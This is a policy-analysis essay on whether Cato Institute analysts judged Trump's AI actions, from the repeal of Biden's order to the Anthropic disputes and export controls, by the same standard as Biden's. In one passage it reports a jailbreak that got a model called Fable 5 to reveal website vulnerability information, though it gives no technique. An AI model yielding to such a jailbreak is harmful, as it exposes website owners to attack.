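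Mehra expected a challenger to rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress has granted a power of extraordinary economic or political significance unless it has clearly said so. She acknowledged that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, but thought they might extend it to executive orders. She had no dollar figures for the cost of compliance, and Commerce's low estimate of the work involved would have made economic significance hard to show. Political significance would have been easier to argue, given how many legislatures were debating AI.

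She also pointed to *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision about President Clinton's order on federal contractors. In her account, the court held that even a broadly worded statute requires a clear link between a president's order and the statute's purposes. The reports on clusters and security would probably have passed that test, but the red-team reports might not have without a better explanation than the order gave.

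The critics have a stronger case that Biden was unwise to use the act than that the act did not allow the requirement. As Chilson told Mace, the order offered "no limiting principle" that would keep a later president from making similar demands in other fields. The confidentiality rule would limit only what officials could publish, not what they could ask for.

Congress has to keep renewing the DPA and can narrow it each time, so Mace went too far in saying that the powers Biden claimed had "no logical sunset". The National Taxpayers Union proposed that Congress narrow the act by defining its uses more tightly and requiring congressional approval for new interpretations. Those changes would address Huddleston's concern about the separation of powers more directly than repealing a single order, which left section 705 as broad as before. The bill that the House committee approved in 2026 would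 extend the act to 2031 and restrict Title I, but the main changes that the Congressional Research Service lists include no new limit on the president's power to demand information from companies.

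## How did Cato receive the repeal, and has it judged Trump by the same standard?

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Executive Order 14110. Trump did so on January 20, 2025, in an order canceling more than 60 of Biden's directives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and called for an AI action plan within 180 days. The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the text.

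### What the repeal ended

The reporting requirement stopped immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Nothing suggests that Commerce ever finished its proposed rule for quarterly reports. It is unclear whether the department formally withdrew the proposal, but the order it was meant to implement had been repealed.

Much of the rest survived. At the end of 2024, the Biden administration reported that agencies had met their goals under the order, except for a few with 2025 deadlines, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). The repeal did not erase finished studies and guidelines. The White House budget office did not replace Biden's two memos on how agencies use and buy AI until April 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. Trump at first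 kept two other orders that Biden had signed in January 2025, one on AI data centers and one on cybersecurity.

The AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body set up to test advanced models, also remained after the repeal. The Conference Board noted that it had its own legal basis, and the administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trump had therefore removed the compulsory reports but kept much of the voluntary work. This fit Huddleston's argument fairly well, since she had objected mainly to compulsion and to the president acting alone.

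### A quiet reception

Other opponents of the order welcomed its repeal. Americans for Prosperity praised the end of a "classic case of government overreach" and said the repeal preserved the proper limits of presidential emergency powers, according to The Washington Times (2025). Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation called Trump's actions a good start. In an analysis, the R Street Institute credited the White House with returning AI policy to "a more sensible and constitutional footing".

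Cato's analysts appear to have published no such welcome in January or February 2025. The evidence that they favored the repeal is their earlier case against the order and their later praise for Trump's deregulatory aims. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) is a neutral account written for the legal site Lawfare the day after the repeal. Kevin Frazier has since written for Cato, but he was then at the University of Texas, so his article is not evidence of Cato's view.

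Cato's earliest known comment on the repeal came soon after February 18, in a post about Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris. The post was probably by Matt Mittelsteadt, a Cato research fellow who also discussed the speech in *The White House’s Confused & Chilling Message on AI Regulation*, an episode of the institute's podcast. The post mentions the repeal only to warn that Trump could still introduce "problematic regulations" of his own. Vance had promised to ensure that American AI systems were "free from ideological bias", which the post argues he could do only by regulating what models say or by pressuring companies to follow his party's line.

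The same worry applied to the order that replaced Biden's, Executive Order 14179, in which Trump had called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That March, *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*, which did not mention the repeal, urged the White House science office to drop the idea and oppose government-imposed bias instead. Mittelsteadt argued that developers cannot remove bias completely and that trying to satisfy officials would slow their releases. He also warned that tariffs would raise the cost of data centers. American factories supplied only 20 percent of the country's power transformers, and buyers were already waiting 120 to 210 weeks for them.

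When the administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Mittelsteadt gave a mixed verdict in a Cato Institute statement. He liked its emphasis on innovation, open-source models and cyber defense, and its promise to identify onerous federal rules. He said its "biggest error" was using government purchasing to shape the ideology of AI models. He also criticized a plan to use federal AI grants to discourage state regulation, arguing that the money was unlikely to be enough to change state policy and that the plan would distract officials from funding the best projects.

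Inserra had made a similar complaint about Biden's order, which he said put "normative pressure" on speech. Mittelsteadt had firmer grounds for his complaint about Trump, because a company that wants a federal contract has a direct reason to adjust its model. On speech, Cato's analysts held Trump to at least the standard they had applied to Biden.

### The order against state AI laws

They were gentler about the order Trump signed against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court, and other agencies to take steps that could include conditions on federal funding. The order did not override any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts pointed out. Earlier that year, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove the proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws from a budget bill, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025),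 another law firm.

A Cato Institute post called the order "a positive step". Huddleston almost certainly wrote it, since the post's author claims a 2019 article on state privacy laws that Huddleston wrote with Ian Adams. She welcomed the order's recognition that a patchwork of state rules could disrupt AI development. She also saw signs of new interest in the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states and which courts also use to strike down state laws that burden it.

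This position was familiar to Huddleston. *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information* (2025) had responded that September to the administration's question about which state laws were harming the national economy.

Huddleston did express reservations in the post, noting that the next president could revoke the order and raising concerns about its directions to the Federal Trade Commission. Those directions are relevant to presidential power because the FTC is an independent agency, and Biden had only "encouraged" such agencies to help with his order. But she did not repeat her main constitutional complaint of 2024, that a president should not act alone while Congress is working on AI. That complaint would have been stronger here, because the Senate had just rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite*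 (2025) argued that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president power to override state AI laws, and that he was trying to "strong-arm" states into abandoning them.

Factual differences explain some of Huddleston's mildness. A president may tell his own lawyers to sue, and judges decide whether the state law survives, whereas Section 4.2 put duties directly on private companies. But the funding conditions could pressure states without a court ruling, and Mittelsteadt had criticized a similar plan five months earlier.

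Huddleston's own explanation was about policy. She thought it was a good sign that a president was using an executive order against disruptive regulation rather than against "technological development". That is a reason to prefer Trump's aims to Biden's, but it does not address her earlier objection to the method.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The DPA returned to AI policy on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth threatened to use the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic's military contract ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Hegseth wanted it to permit any lawful use. By Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently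 dropped the DPA threat and decided to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation for suppliers that the government considers a danger to national security.

Huddleston objected at once. The Cato Institute's news release *Expert Available* (2026) summarized her view that the threat was an "overstep by the executive branch". She warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies how far the government would go to change their products, and could encourage foreign governments to make similar demands of American firms. The passage does not discuss whether the DPA allowed what Hegseth wanted. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought that depended on exactly what the Pentagon was demanding, because the act is ambiguous in ways that help both sides.

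Anthropic sued on March 9, and Cato joined a brief supporting the company. The brief stated a position of the institute itself, whereas individual analysts had made the criticism of Biden's order. Thomas Berry, who directs Cato's center for constitutional studies, wrote in a Cato Institute release that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to change its algorithm and guidelines, which he called "retaliation against protected speech". Huddleston continued her criticism in the Cato Institute's *Cato Expert* (2026) after a court hearing in March. In April, *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (Huddleston, 2026) again raised the question of government power over private business.

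It was easy to be consistent in this case, because anyone who thought Biden's order was overreach would be expected to object to Hegseth's demand too. Biden had asked a class of companies for information and placed no limits on their products, while Hegseth gave one company a few days to change the terms on which it sold its product. Still, Huddleston had warned in 2024 that a later president might misuse the power Biden had claimed, and she held to that point under Trump, whose AI policy she often preferred.

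The dispute did not turn Cato's analysts against the rest of Trump's program. Another Cato Institute post was broadly favorable to the White House's March 2026 proposal for a national AI law, which its author saw as a continued commitment to the light-touch approach. But the White House also wanted Congress to stop the government from coercing AI companies over content, and the author wrote that this showed "an apparent hypocrisy" given the White House's treatment of Anthropic.

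### Early access and export controls

In spring 2026, some officials considered vetting AI models before release because new ones could find and exploit software flaws. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, said the reported plan looked "remarkably similar" to the reporting requirement Trump had repealed, and was arguably more intrusive.

Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at Cato, criticized the change of direction in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He thought the Trump administration "had it right the first time" and that officials who reached for regulation after every advance hardly had a policy. For testing, he wanted the government to rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tested models before release under voluntary agreements with most of the leading companies. The Biden administration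 had founded the center as the AI Safety Institute.

Trump signed a softer version on June 2. It asked companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The order also expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted. Trump was asking for the models themselves, rather than the information about them that Biden had demanded. But companies could refuse, so on paper an analyst who had objected to compulsion had less reason to object.

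That changed on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A report from Amazon researchers had prompted the order. It described a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to reveal information about weaknesses in websites.

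Cato published a sharp response the next day. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, judged the action by tests that legal philosophers use for the rule of law:

- People should know the rules that govern them, but the public learned of this decision from Anthropic, not from the government.
- They should be able to adjust their behavior in advance, but hardly anyone had expected export controls on access to a model.
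- Officials should act only where they have clear authority, and Frazier doubted that Congress had meant export law to reach AI models.

He added that the government should treat similar cases the same way. Other companies offered models with advanced cyber abilities, so they should have received letters too if the danger was real.

Frazier's legal doubts were reasonable but not conclusive. Rozenshtein, his frequent co-author, called the legal authority for the order "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats as unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreign user sends its model a prompt and gets a reply. Frazier's complaints about secrecy and surprise are stronger because they hold even if the order was lawful.

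In July, Londoño (2026) went further in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, arguing that the June order and the export controls together amounted to a "licensing system in disguise". Companies could decline the voluntary tests, but they had now seen what the government might do to a model it disliked. He compared the arrangement unfavorably with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. He thought FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" for AI, but at least Congress defines the FDA's powers, and the agency must give technical reasons that a company can challenge. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate privately with the White House to get its models back.

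This was harsher than most of what Cato's analysts had said about Biden, justifiably so, because the government had taken two products off the market for more than two weeks, while nobody had to withdraw a model because of Section 4.2. Biden's reporting requirement would also have met most of Frazier's tests. It was published, set a numerical threshold, allowed 90 days before the first reports, and applied to every company above the threshold. Its weakness was its legal authority. Neither Frazier nor Londoño drew this comparison, which would have been hard to reconcile with their colleagues' earlier claim that Biden's order was a serious departure from American practice.

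### What Londoño wants from Congress

By autumn 2026, Londoño was writing much of Cato's commentary on federal AI policy. In October, the White House and several leading AI companies announced a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a step toward the industry regulating itself. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

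That was a mild response to an agreement with the administration he had accused three months earlier of running a disguised licensing system. His July argument gives a reason for suspicion, because a company may sign a voluntary commitment partly out of fear of the consequences of refusing. A week later, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) returned to that danger, arguing that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. He considered limits on government as urgent as limits on the companies.

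He wants Congress to set those limits by statute, along with clear standards that apply only to significant risks. He also wants a federal law to replace state rules. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, reviewed a proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell and insisted that any federal framework be "a unifying, preemptive statute". Congress has begun drafting legislation. In June, Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, had examined a 300-page draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

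After the midterm elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) noted that many members of Congress wanted heavy-handed regulation but would need a bill that could survive Trump's veto. Londoño expected this to favor a light-touch law that still dealt with the main concerns. But Trump could also veto the limits on presidential power that Londoño had called for in October.
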